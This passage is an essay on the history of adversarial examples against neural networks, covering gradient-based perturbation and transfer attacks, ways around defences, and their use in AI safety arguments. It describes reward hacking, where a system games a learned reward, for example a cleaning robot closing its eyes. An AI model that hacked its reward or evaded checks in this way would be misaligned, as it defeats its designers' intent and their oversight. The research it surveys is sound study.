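# Adversarial examples as early evidence for long-term AI safety concerns

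## How small changes to an image came to fool neural networks, 2013–2015

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the classic case, someone alters a photograph too faintly for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they reported that they could do this to every image they tried, on every neural network they studied.

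The result puzzled people who worked on image recognition. It also drew the attention of a smaller group of researchers who worried about what far more capable AI systems might one day do. Some of them reasoned that if a network can sort photographs well without learning what its designers meant by "dog" or "bus", a system that learns its goal from examples may also miss what its designers meant by that goal. How well the result supports this inference depends on its details, which are easier to follow with some idea of how an image classifier works.

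### What a classifier computes

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. An image classifier is a function that takes such a list, gives a score to every label in a fixed set, and answers with the label that scores highest. Most classifiers rescale the scores so that they add up to one, and researchers call the highest rescaled score the classifier's confidence. Most of the early experiments used pictures from two collections, ImageNet and MNIST. ImageNet's 2012 training set has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers.

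A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a small modification such as replacing negative sums with zero. A large network has millions of weights, and training starts with random ones. For each picture, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score and falls towards zero as that score approaches one. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of pictures until the loss stops falling much.

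The same procedure can also compute the gradient for the picture, holding the weights fixed and measuring how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. The result is another list, with 150,528 entries. For anyone who wants to make the classifier do worse, it gives the direction in which to push each pixel value and how much each push would matter. The change added to the picture is called the perturbation, and its size, ε, is the most that any one pixel value may change. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright) the smallest possible change is 1/255, which no person can see.

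### The search of 2013

According to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of attacks on learning systems, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret and visualise what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network classify it differently, and they expected that change to be meaningful, such as a new background or a visible alteration to the object.

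Their search has a compact statement. Let x be a picture with n pixel values between 0 and 1, let f(x) be the label the network gives it, and pick some wrong label l. Then find the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first condition demands the wrong label, and the second keeps every pixel value within the range of a real picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a function as irregular as a deep network, so the group solved an easier problem in its place:

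minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss term is low when the network gives the altered picture the label l, and c sets how large the penalty is for changing the picture. The group used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to find the altered picture, and searched for a value of c at which the network gave that picture the label l.

The changes were almost invisible. The group showed photographs that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network from 2012, had labelled correctly, next to altered copies that it labelled "ostrich" every time. They had chosen the photographs at random and discarded none. Over 64 examples, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

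The digit experiments showed that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. One small network misclassified 1.64% of unseen digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on its own training digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same digits. Noise of size 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

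The group's second, odder finding was that an adversarial example made for one network often fooled others trained separately, which is called transfer. They first tested this on networks of different designs trained on the same digits, and between 2% and 87% of the altered digits also fooled the second network, depending on the pair. Because quirks in the shared data might explain this, they then split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images, trained networks on each half, and altered test digits to fool one network at a time.

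At their original size, the perturbations transferred only weakly between networks trained on different halves of the data. Digits altered to fool a network trained on the first half produced an error rate of 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.1% for unaltered digits and 2.4% for digits with random noise of equal size. When the group scaled the same perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that larger size left it at 2.7%. Across all pairings between the halves, the scaled-up perturbations produced error rates from 22% to 50%. The 2013 results therefore showed real but partial transfer between separate data, and strong transfer needed changes averaging a tenth of the distance from black to white, considerably more than the ostrich pictures had needed.

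Szegedy and colleagues offered one measurement and one guess to explain why a network that handles new pictures well can fail on near-copies of them. They calculated an upper bound on how far each layer of AlexNet could stretch the difference between two inputs. The bounds for the eight layers with weights ran from 2.75 to 11, and because each layer feeds the next, they multiply to roughly 790,000. A product this large leaves room for small perturbations to have large effects, which a small product would have ruled out, but it doesn't prove that they do, because real pictures may never come near the bound. The researchers also guessed that adversarial inputs are so rare that ordinary test pictures almost never hit one, but so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every picture, as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They admitted that they did not understand the matter deeply.

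### Why many tiny changes add up

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a plainer cause. Their argument starts with a single linear unit, one that only multiplies and adds. Write w for its list of weights and x for its inputs, so that its output is w·x, the sum of each weight times its input. Add a perturbation η, and the output becomes:

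w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Adding a small change η to the input shifts the weighted sum by w·η, where w is the vector of weights. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the shift is largest when every input changes by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). Each term in w·η is then ε times the size of the corresponding weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is ε·m·n.

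The colour picture above has n = 150,528 inputs. If m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, a single step in an image file, the output shifts by (1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 5.9. If every input changes by the same amount but each in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel. When all the weights have size m, the typical shift is then ε·m·√n, or about 0.015, which is nearly 400 times smaller. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the output is the log-odds of a label. A shift of 5.9 raises the label's probability from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 raises it from 5% to about 5.07%.

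The weight size in this example is invented, but the scaling holds generally. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the visible size of the change, ε, stays the same. With the same m and ε, a digit of 784 pixels would allow a shift of only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people have poor intuitions about this because they have no experience of living in hundreds of dimensions, where many small effects can add up to a large one.

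Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from linear pieces, because such networks are easier to train. If the network behaves almost linearly in the neighbourhood of a picture, then its loss J there is close to a tilted plane, the gradient with respect to the picture plays the part of w, and the same reasoning gives the most harmful perturbation directly:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

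Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x. The three researchers named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation for each one.

The standard illustration comes from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the number scale that GoogLeNet uses. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

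On MNIST digits, the method raised a strong network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The changes were easy to see, because ε was 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. The researchers defended this choice on the grounds that each MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The digit result therefore concerns visible changes that should not affect the answer, unlike the panda, where nobody can notice the change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

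The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear account, since a single straight step would often miss if adversarial inputs sat in tiny scattered pockets. The researchers also moved one digit further and further along the perturbation's direction, and found that its scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers held over a wide stretch. On this view, adversarial examples transfer between networks because separately trained networks learn similar weights for the same task, so a direction that hurts one is likely to hurt another. To check, the researchers made adversarial digits on a deep network and showed them to two simpler classifiers, a linear one and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the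 time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers conceded that linearity did not explain every mistake, and others later tested the account against rival explanations.

The RBF network got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, so its confidence at least reflected its uncertainty. However, such networks generalise badly, and when the researchers tried to train deeper networks with enough of this kind of curvature to resist perturbation, the networks failed to fit even their training data. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks did not help much either, as the error rate was still 91.1%. If the linear account is right, the weakness comes from the same property that makes large networks practical to train, which is more troubling than a shortage of data would be.

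### Training on the altered pictures

Since the correct label of an altered picture is known, a model can be trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a remedy called adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried it. They mixed a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the digits on which they trained a small network. Its error on ordinary test digits was below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. But each adversarial example needed its own slow optimisation, which made large-scale experiments impractical.

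The fast method removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an average of two:

½·J(x, y) + ½·J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), y)

The training objective combines the loss on the ordinary picture x, with its correct label y, and the loss on a freshly altered copy with the same label. The program recomputes the perturbation as the weights change, so the network always trains against attacks on its current weights. This training cut error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% in a larger network. In control runs, training with random noise of the same size barely improved resistance, leaving error on adversarial digits at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

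These numbers cover only the single-step attack that supplied the training examples, and an attacker who knows about the defence can use a different one. Even against the single-step attack, the retrained network misclassified some altered digits, with an average confidence of 81.4% in those wrong answers. Later defences had to withstand stronger attacks.

### Pictures that look like nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), released the same month, December 2014, described a different kind of failure. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with random or very simple images. Their program repeatedly changed the images at random and kept, for each class, the one that the network had scored highest so far. After many rounds, a network trained to recognize digits labeled images with 99.99% confidence even though a person sees no digit in them. Some looked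 like television static and others like abstract patterns of strokes.

ImageNet networks were harder to fool with static. When the program altered pixels one by one, the median confidence over all 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. With a second way of encoding the images, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to the network's confidence on real photographs. The three researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, which people had already bred by hand using this encoding. They were not trying to deceive the network, and the program searched only for high scores.

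The images did, however, share features with the classes the networks assigned them to. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "remote control" was a grid of buttons. A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so a feature found in only one class can produce a high score without the rest of the object. In many of the images the pattern repeated, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence usually dropped a little. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects.

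The bred images differ from slightly perturbed photographs in their starting point and in the kind of mistake the network makes. The panda picture starts as a correctly classified photograph and changes very slightly, just enough to cross a boundary between classes. A person still sees a panda, so the network's new label is wrong. The bred images lie far from any photograph in the training set, in regions that the classifier still had to assign to some class. A person sees no object in them and none of the available labels is correct, so the network's mistake is its confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues, who called such inputs "rubbish class" examples, thought the breeding unnecessary because random noise drew a confident digit label from one of their networks 98.35% of the time. Some of that came from the rescaling that forces scores to add up to one. When they let the network score each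 digit independently, the figure dropped to 68%.

These images also transferred between networks, though more weakly. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images bred on GoogLeNet. Retraining gave mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" class to the digit network, retrained it on the bred images, and bred new ones. After 15 rounds of this, the program could still produce images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, possibly because the bred patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

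### Earlier attacks on spam and malware filters

By 2013, deliberately misleading a learned classifier was already a familiar idea, at least in computer security. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalised for each word he changes. The filter was a linear classifier that added up the evidence from each word separately, so a spammer could defeat it by adding harmless words until the total favoured "not spam". It missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter that took the spammer's best strategy into account missed 93.

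*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that uses the gradient of a classifier's score. The attacker repeatedly changes a malicious input in the direction that lowers the score, within a limit on the total change, until the classifier labels it harmless. Biggio and colleagues visibly altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier labelled it 7, then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can easily add content to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking the file. Even so, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker with no access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the paper, count this as the first demonstration of transfer,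 in which an attack built against one model also works on another, and date the whole field to 2004. The priority claim is their own, though the dates support it on spam.

The security researchers concluded that a classifier should be tested against someone who wants to beat it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead drew a conclusion about learning. They wrote that classifiers that do excellently on test pictures "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label", and compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on ordinary inputs but proves fake on others. Their experiments measured errors and confidence, which did not test this interpretation directly, because a network can make a confident error for more than one reason.

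## What AI safety researchers said the finding showed

Around the time Goodfellow and colleagues drew their conclusion about concepts, researchers worried about the long-term risks of AI were making a similar argument about goals, using other examples. Adversarial examples first appeared in their main research agendas in 2016, and the people who then discussed them drew several different conclusions.

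### Tanks and mechanical smiles, 2014–2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how to ensure that machines more intelligent than people act in people's interests. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its research programme. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write down in full what people want, even for simple tasks, so a machine would have to learn it from examples. They compared this with recognising cats in images. Nobody can write a rule for that, but programmers can build a system that learns to do it from labelled pictures.

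Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, took the comparison further. A machine that learns values would sort outcomes, the states of the world its actions might bring about, much as an image recogniser sorts images. It would then choose the action that leads to the highest-rated outcome. On this view, a weakness in image classifiers matters directly for learned goals. But Soares did not mention adversarial examples, nor had he and Fallenstein in their earlier discussion of learned values.

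Soares illustrated the danger with a story from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Someone trained a classifier to tell whether a picture of woods had a tank hidden in it. The classifier did extremely well on pictures held back from training, then did badly on new ones. The photographers had taken the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness.

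Soares's second example was Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares objected that the intelligent system would mostly manufacture cheap mechanical dolls that the recogniser would classify as happy, a flaw Hibbard had acknowledged in 2012. Labelled examples would not necessarily prevent this. If the designers gave high ratings to happy people and low ratings to suffering people, the simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable. The designers could easily forget to include a smiling doll with a low rating, because its low value would seem too obvious to need stating.

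The tank story and the panda picture show different failures. The tank photographs fit two rules equally well, one about tanks and one about the weather, and the classifier's mistake showed up on the first ordinary pictures taken in different weather. More varied photographs would probably have fixed it. The networks that misread altered photographs had trained on more than a million varied pictures, and they still did well on new ones unless someone calculated a change that would cause an error. The tank story is also weak evidence, since both Soares and later MIRI writers call it a parable.

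Soares made a separate argument about what happens when a powerful system maximises a flawed goal. He quoted a 2014 online comment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell considered a goal that depends on only k of the n variables that describe the world. A system that maximises such a goal will often set the other variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hinder the goal and may help slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible for them. In the doll example, the goal counts happy-looking, human-shaped objects but leaves out their size and moral worth. Real people who look happy also have human size and moral worth, but the highest count comes from tiny objects that have neither.

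Soares cited a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell as evidence that search finds solutions of this kind. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The winning design used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program had no opponent and no intention to cheat, and its design passed the test. So MIRI had an argument about search without an attacker, supported by an experiment, before its researchers wrote about adversarial examples in these agendas.

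Two other documents from 2015 also leave out adversarial examples, although both discuss how learned systems fail. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) in January, and it became the basis for an open letter that nearly 7,000 people signed. The draft's section on security covers software flaws, cyberattacks and the use of machine learning to detect intruders. In a passage on long-term research, they ask how learned versions of high-level human concepts will generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", and note that little work exists on the subject. Adversarial examples would have been a natural but imperfect illustration, since a picture of a panda with invisible noise added is hardly a new context. The published article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), which came out that winter under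 the same title, keeps this passage and adds nothing about adversarial examples.

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, listed fragility as one of four faults in the models of the time. His evidence was a program that picks out names in text, which was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. The second dataset was ordinary data from a different source, and none of his twenty references concerns adversarial examples.

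Steinhardt's essay argues that machines will gain knowledge more easily than good values. A system that has learned false facts will make wrong predictions, which it can notice and correct, but a system that has learned the wrong values may never encounter anything that shows they are wrong. If he is right, a flaw in learned goals could persist while the corresponding flaw in perception disappears. That makes learned goals more worrying, but it also means that evidence about image classifiers, good or bad, applies to goals less directly than the cat comparison suggests.

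### A learned reward as something to attack, 2016

In 2016 many AI researchers still thought it a mistake to discuss long-term risks at all. Conn (2016), in the *Transcript* of a Future of Life Institute interview with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum, recalled watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers repeatedly insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had recently tried to avoid this dispute in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper discussed accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and chose five problems that researchers could study with existing methods. Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and complained there that earlier discussion had been mostly hypothetical, but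 he still called the five problems long-term research questions. Steinhardt was a co-author of the paper, so adversarial examples entered his published work on safety within about a year of an essay that had left them out.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses adversarial examples in its section on reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Reward hacking happens when it earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking, one of which is that sophisticated rewards must refer to abstract concepts. A person can't write a formula for "the customer is satisfied", so a neural network may have to learn it, and neural networks can be vulnerable to adversarial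 inputs. The paper adds that a learned reward with many input dimensions may be open to hacking if its value is wrongly and extremely high along even one of them.

Amodei and colleagues wrote cautiously throughout, saying that a learned reward "may" be vulnerable. Their concern differs from what Goodfellow and colleagues had concluded because it does not require that the network has failed to learn the concept in general. A reward network could score nearly every ordinary situation as a person would, yet changing the input in one particular direction could still raise its score for no good reason. The linear account of adversarial examples is a reason to expect such directions, though Amodei and colleagues did not develop the connection.

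*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that a reward function can be exploited without an outside attacker. Training pushes the program towards anything that raises its reward, whether or not the designer would approve, so the program and its reward function are in effect opponents. The reward function is usually at a disadvantage because it stays fixed while the program explores. One of the paper's proposals was to make the reward function a second system that looks for situations the program rates highly and a person rates low. This resembles adversarial training, which also searches for mistakes to produce corrected examples. The paper warned that the proposal would work only if the checking system were, in some sense, more powerful than the program it checks.

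"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested combining several reward functions, which might be harder to hack than one, but noted that some bad behaviour could raise all the rewards together. This is a serious caveat because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, so one input may fool several reward networks at once. The paper also proposed training the reward function in advance and then freezing it. The program could not then tamper with the reward function, but the reward function could not learn from the mistakes that the program uncovers.

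*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists adversarial training as a possible defence against reward hacking, but says that adversarial inputs are "just one manifestation of reward hacking", so resistance to them would solve only part of the problem. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, and this could happen even if its reward came from a hand-written formula instead of a neural network. The paper says that reward hacking might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or might be easy to correct, but predicts that it will become more common as programs and their surroundings grow more complex.

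### Unwarranted confidence and strange edge cases

In 2016 MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, this time about systems that resemble existing machine learning. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the paper by Amodei and colleagues and acknowledge a fair amount of overlap with it. They wanted much stronger guarantees than engineers usually do, for example that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes at all. By that standard, a failure matters even if it almost never happens by chance. They used the adversarial-example papers for two separate purposes.

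Researchers first used the finding to discuss cases that the training data leave undecided. Taylor and colleagues cited the same 1992 article as Soares for the tank story, but in their version the network was meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. They wanted a classifier that would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask a person for help. They wrote that neural networks do not do this by default because they are "notoriously overconfident in their classifications", citing Goodfellow and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues.

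The images that Nguyen and colleagues bred fit this use well because the training photographs gave no guidance about them, but the panda picture fits poorly because a person would not find the altered photograph ambiguous. Taylor and colleagues discussed a remedy, "Knows What It Knows" learning, that also works less well for such pictures. In this method, a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. The known efficient versions handle only simple kinds of hypothesis. Even if someone extended the method to neural networks, networks that shared a mistake would agree on the wrong answer, and the question would not reach a person. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks suggests that such shared mistakes would be common.

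The second use is closer to the concern about goals. Suppose designers want a system to make screwdrivers. The obvious method is to train a classifier on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then have the system produce whatever object the classifier accepts with the highest confidence. Taylor and colleagues expected the result to be an edge case, an object that passes the learned test but is far from anything the designers had in mind, such as an extremely small screwdriver. They explained that a classifier learns which objects to reject from the counterexamples it sees in training, and the search for maximum confidence leads to objects that nobody thought to include among them.

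Taylor and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow and colleagues had found classifiers to be vulnerable to exactly this kind of edge case. That overstates the match, because the best-known experiments in the Goodfellow paper changed a real photograph as little as possible, whereas a system that makes screwdrivers need not stay close to a real screwdriver. The search by Nguyen and colleagues is a much closer model of the screwdriver problem, but Taylor and colleagues cited it for overconfidence, not for this problem.

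Taylor and colleagues had better grounds for doubting that adversarial training would solve the problem. It needs correct labels for strange objects, which people may find hard to judge, and networks trained on many adversarial examples still had others. They also applied the concern to learned rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Taylor and colleagues thought the system would by default learn a simple rule that separates good from bad, so that maximising the learned reward "would likely lead the system towards edge cases". They went further than Amodei and colleagues, who said only that a learned reward might be vulnerable.

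The panda picture appears in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that Jessica Taylor gave at the EA Global conference in 2016 and that MIRI published in written form. The last of the talk's six problems is "edge cases that still satisfy the goal". Taylor's main example was that something tiny, enormous or poisonous may count as a sandwich but be useless as lunch. She gave the panda picture as an example of the same behaviour in existing systems, and predicted that such cases would become more common and more dangerous as systems searched a wider range of solutions than people could consider.

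A poisonous sandwich, however, really is a sandwich, and the trouble is that the designers wanted something narrower than they asked for. The altered photograph does not show a gibbon by anybody's standard, and only the classifier scores it as one. A better description of the goal would help with the first kind of failure. In the second, the designers may have described the goal perfectly, and the error lies in what the network learned. Taylor's remedy, a "conservative" concept that rejects anything unusual, was meant to cover both, though it would also reject some good sandwiches. It is easier to see how it would exclude a sandwich the size of a house than a photograph that looks completely normal.

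Taylor also said that her prediction assumed future AI would resemble present machine learning in many ways and that human-level systems might arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident in all of her assumptions. She pictured an advanced system as a current one that kept earning higher scores on standard tasks. That is a reasonable way to come up with concerns, but it does not show whether systems with higher scores would have fewer adversarial examples or just as many.

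### A safety problem for the present, 2017–2018

In February 2017, six researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, argued in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* that work on adversarial examples should be treated as AI safety research. They wrote that discussions of safety usually concern the hardest question, how to make systems far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. They said adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways. They presented adversarial examples as a concrete problem that researchers could work on in the short term, and asked others to help close the "gap between what designers intend and how algorithms behave".

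This claim is broader and weaker than the one about concepts, because almost any software bug makes a program behave differently from what its designers intended. The post also defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and its examples of danger involve attackers, such as someone who puts stickers or paint on a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for another sign. The researchers did extend the problem to reinforcement learning, where changes too subtle for a person to see made a program that plays Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved up. Those changes affected what the program saw but not its goal of winning the game, so the result concerns perception and does not show whether a learned goal has similar errors.

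Their account of failed defences is more useful to the long-term argument. Most attacks follow the gradient of the model's scores. A designer can remove that gradient, for instance by having the model report only its top label, so that a tiny change in the input produces no visible change in the output. The model still makes the same mistakes, but they are harder to find. An attacker can find them by training a substitute on the model's answers and attacking that, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF detectors. The resulting inputs very often fool the original model.

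The researchers reported that the only two defences with significant success, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had partly worked by accident in this way. Defensive distillation trains a model on the probabilities that an earlier model produced, so that its responses become smoother. Adversarial examples made on another model often succeeded even where a direct attack had failed, and an attacker with more computing power could break either defence. The researchers said this was difficult partly because a defence has to produce good answers for every possible input, while ordinary models need to do well only on the small share of inputs they usually meet. A learned goal would also have to work for every possible input if a system could search freely for inputs that score well.

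In a 2017 talk, "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI", Goodfellow asked whether methods that learn a reward from people are robust. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, named adversarial examples as a problem relevant to both present systems and later, more advanced ones. She was judging what to work on, and someone could agree with her while thinking that adversarial examples reveal nothing about an AI system's goals.

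### The argument in five steps

None of these authors set out a complete argument from the panda to a dangerous machine. Put together, their claims form one with five steps:

1. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input make neural networks give wrong answers.
2. The networks have therefore not learned the concepts that their designers intended.
3. More capable systems will keep the flaw.
4. A goal that a system learns from examples will have the flaw too.
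5. A system that searches for high scores will find the errors in its learned goal without any attacker.

Everyone accepted step 1, which rests on measurements. Goodfellow and colleagues asserted step 2, that the networks had learned the wrong concepts, in 2014. Researchers writing for OpenAI in 2017 claimed only that behaviour departs from what designers intend. MIRI's tank story does describe a network with the wrong concept, but the cause is a biased set of photographs. Amodei and colleagues did not need step 2. A reward that is right almost everywhere can still be badly wrong somewhere, and a search may end up there, so the argument about goals could hold even if step 2 were false.

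Step 3 had the least support. Taylor predicted that edge cases would become more common and more hazardous, and Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common, but both predictions depend on systems that search more widely in more complicated settings. Neither shows that a more accurate network is as easy to fool as a less accurate one. The 2017 report of broken defences covered only the methods of that time. The linear account came closest to giving a reason, since it implies that the weakness should last as long as designers build networks that behave almost linearly, but nobody in this group tested whether the weakness lasted.

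The authors differed in how sure they were of step 4. Amodei and colleagues thought a learned reward might be vulnerable, Taylor and colleagues thought maximising one would probably lead to edge cases, and Goodfellow posed it as a question. Soares had argued in 2015 that a machine could learn the wrong values from biased examples, but his argument did not involve perturbations. Neither 2016 agenda reports an experiment that trained a reward on human judgements and then searched it for errors.

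Step 5 had the most defenders and depended least on adversarial examples, since Russell and Soares had argued for it from variables that an objective leaves out and from the evolved radio. Adversarial examples added a reason to think that a learned score contains errors that a system would benefit from finding. The researchers left open whether a system could reach those errors. The program that altered the panda image could change every pixel directly, while a robot or a trading program can change its reward model's input only through its actions.

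## Whether a fooled network has learned the wrong concept

Step 2 of the argument is that networks fooled by tiny changes have not learned the concepts their designers intended. Critics often call such networks brittle, a looser term that can mean either of two faults. A network may sort photographs by patterns that people do not use, and so have learned a different concept that picks out nearly the same photographs. Or it may have learned roughly the right patterns but still misclassify scattered inputs that almost never occur among ordinary photographs.

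Experiments can help separate these faults. If networks learn real but unfamiliar patterns in the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and those patterns should help classify new photographs. Stray mistakes should differ from one network to the next, and a second network should learn nothing useful from them.

### Doing what the training asked

One early view was that "the network is doing exactly what it's designed to do", as Shalizi (2014) put it in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. Shalizi wrote these slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, a month before the panda picture appeared, and posted them online in 2019. Training scores a network only on pictures from one source. Shalizi reasoned that even ten million pictures are isolated points with big gaps around them, and that a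 network can do very well on new pictures from the same source whatever it does in the gaps. Nothing in the procedure requires it to give two nearly identical pictures the same label.

Shalizi inferred that people and the network represent pictures very differently, because the network can distinguish a picture from its adversarial copy and people cannot. After Nguyen and colleagues published their evolved images, he added that the boundaries at which people and networks change their answers are nothing alike. He called the earlier ideas speculative, and they are hard to test, because almost any behaviour in the gaps would fit them. But they separate what the designers intended from what they asked for. If he was right, a brittle network did what its designers asked, but their request was incomplete.

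### Whether networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples to suggest that networks had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. The linear account, on which thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, gives that conclusion little support, because the changes would add up just as much if every weight represented something sensible. On this account, "brittle" means only that the network is oversensitive.

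Taken literally, the account predicts that a picture and its altered copy lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. This can be checked for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero, because the slope of such a network changes only where a unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) present an algorithm that finds every such change along the straight line between two inputs. They ran it on digits and small colour photographs, each paired with a copy that the fast gradient sign method had altered enough to change the network's label.

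The line from a picture to its adversarial copy crossed many of the network's linear pieces. In one set of comparisons, the median adversarial line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, so the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack. The gradients along the adversarial line also differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

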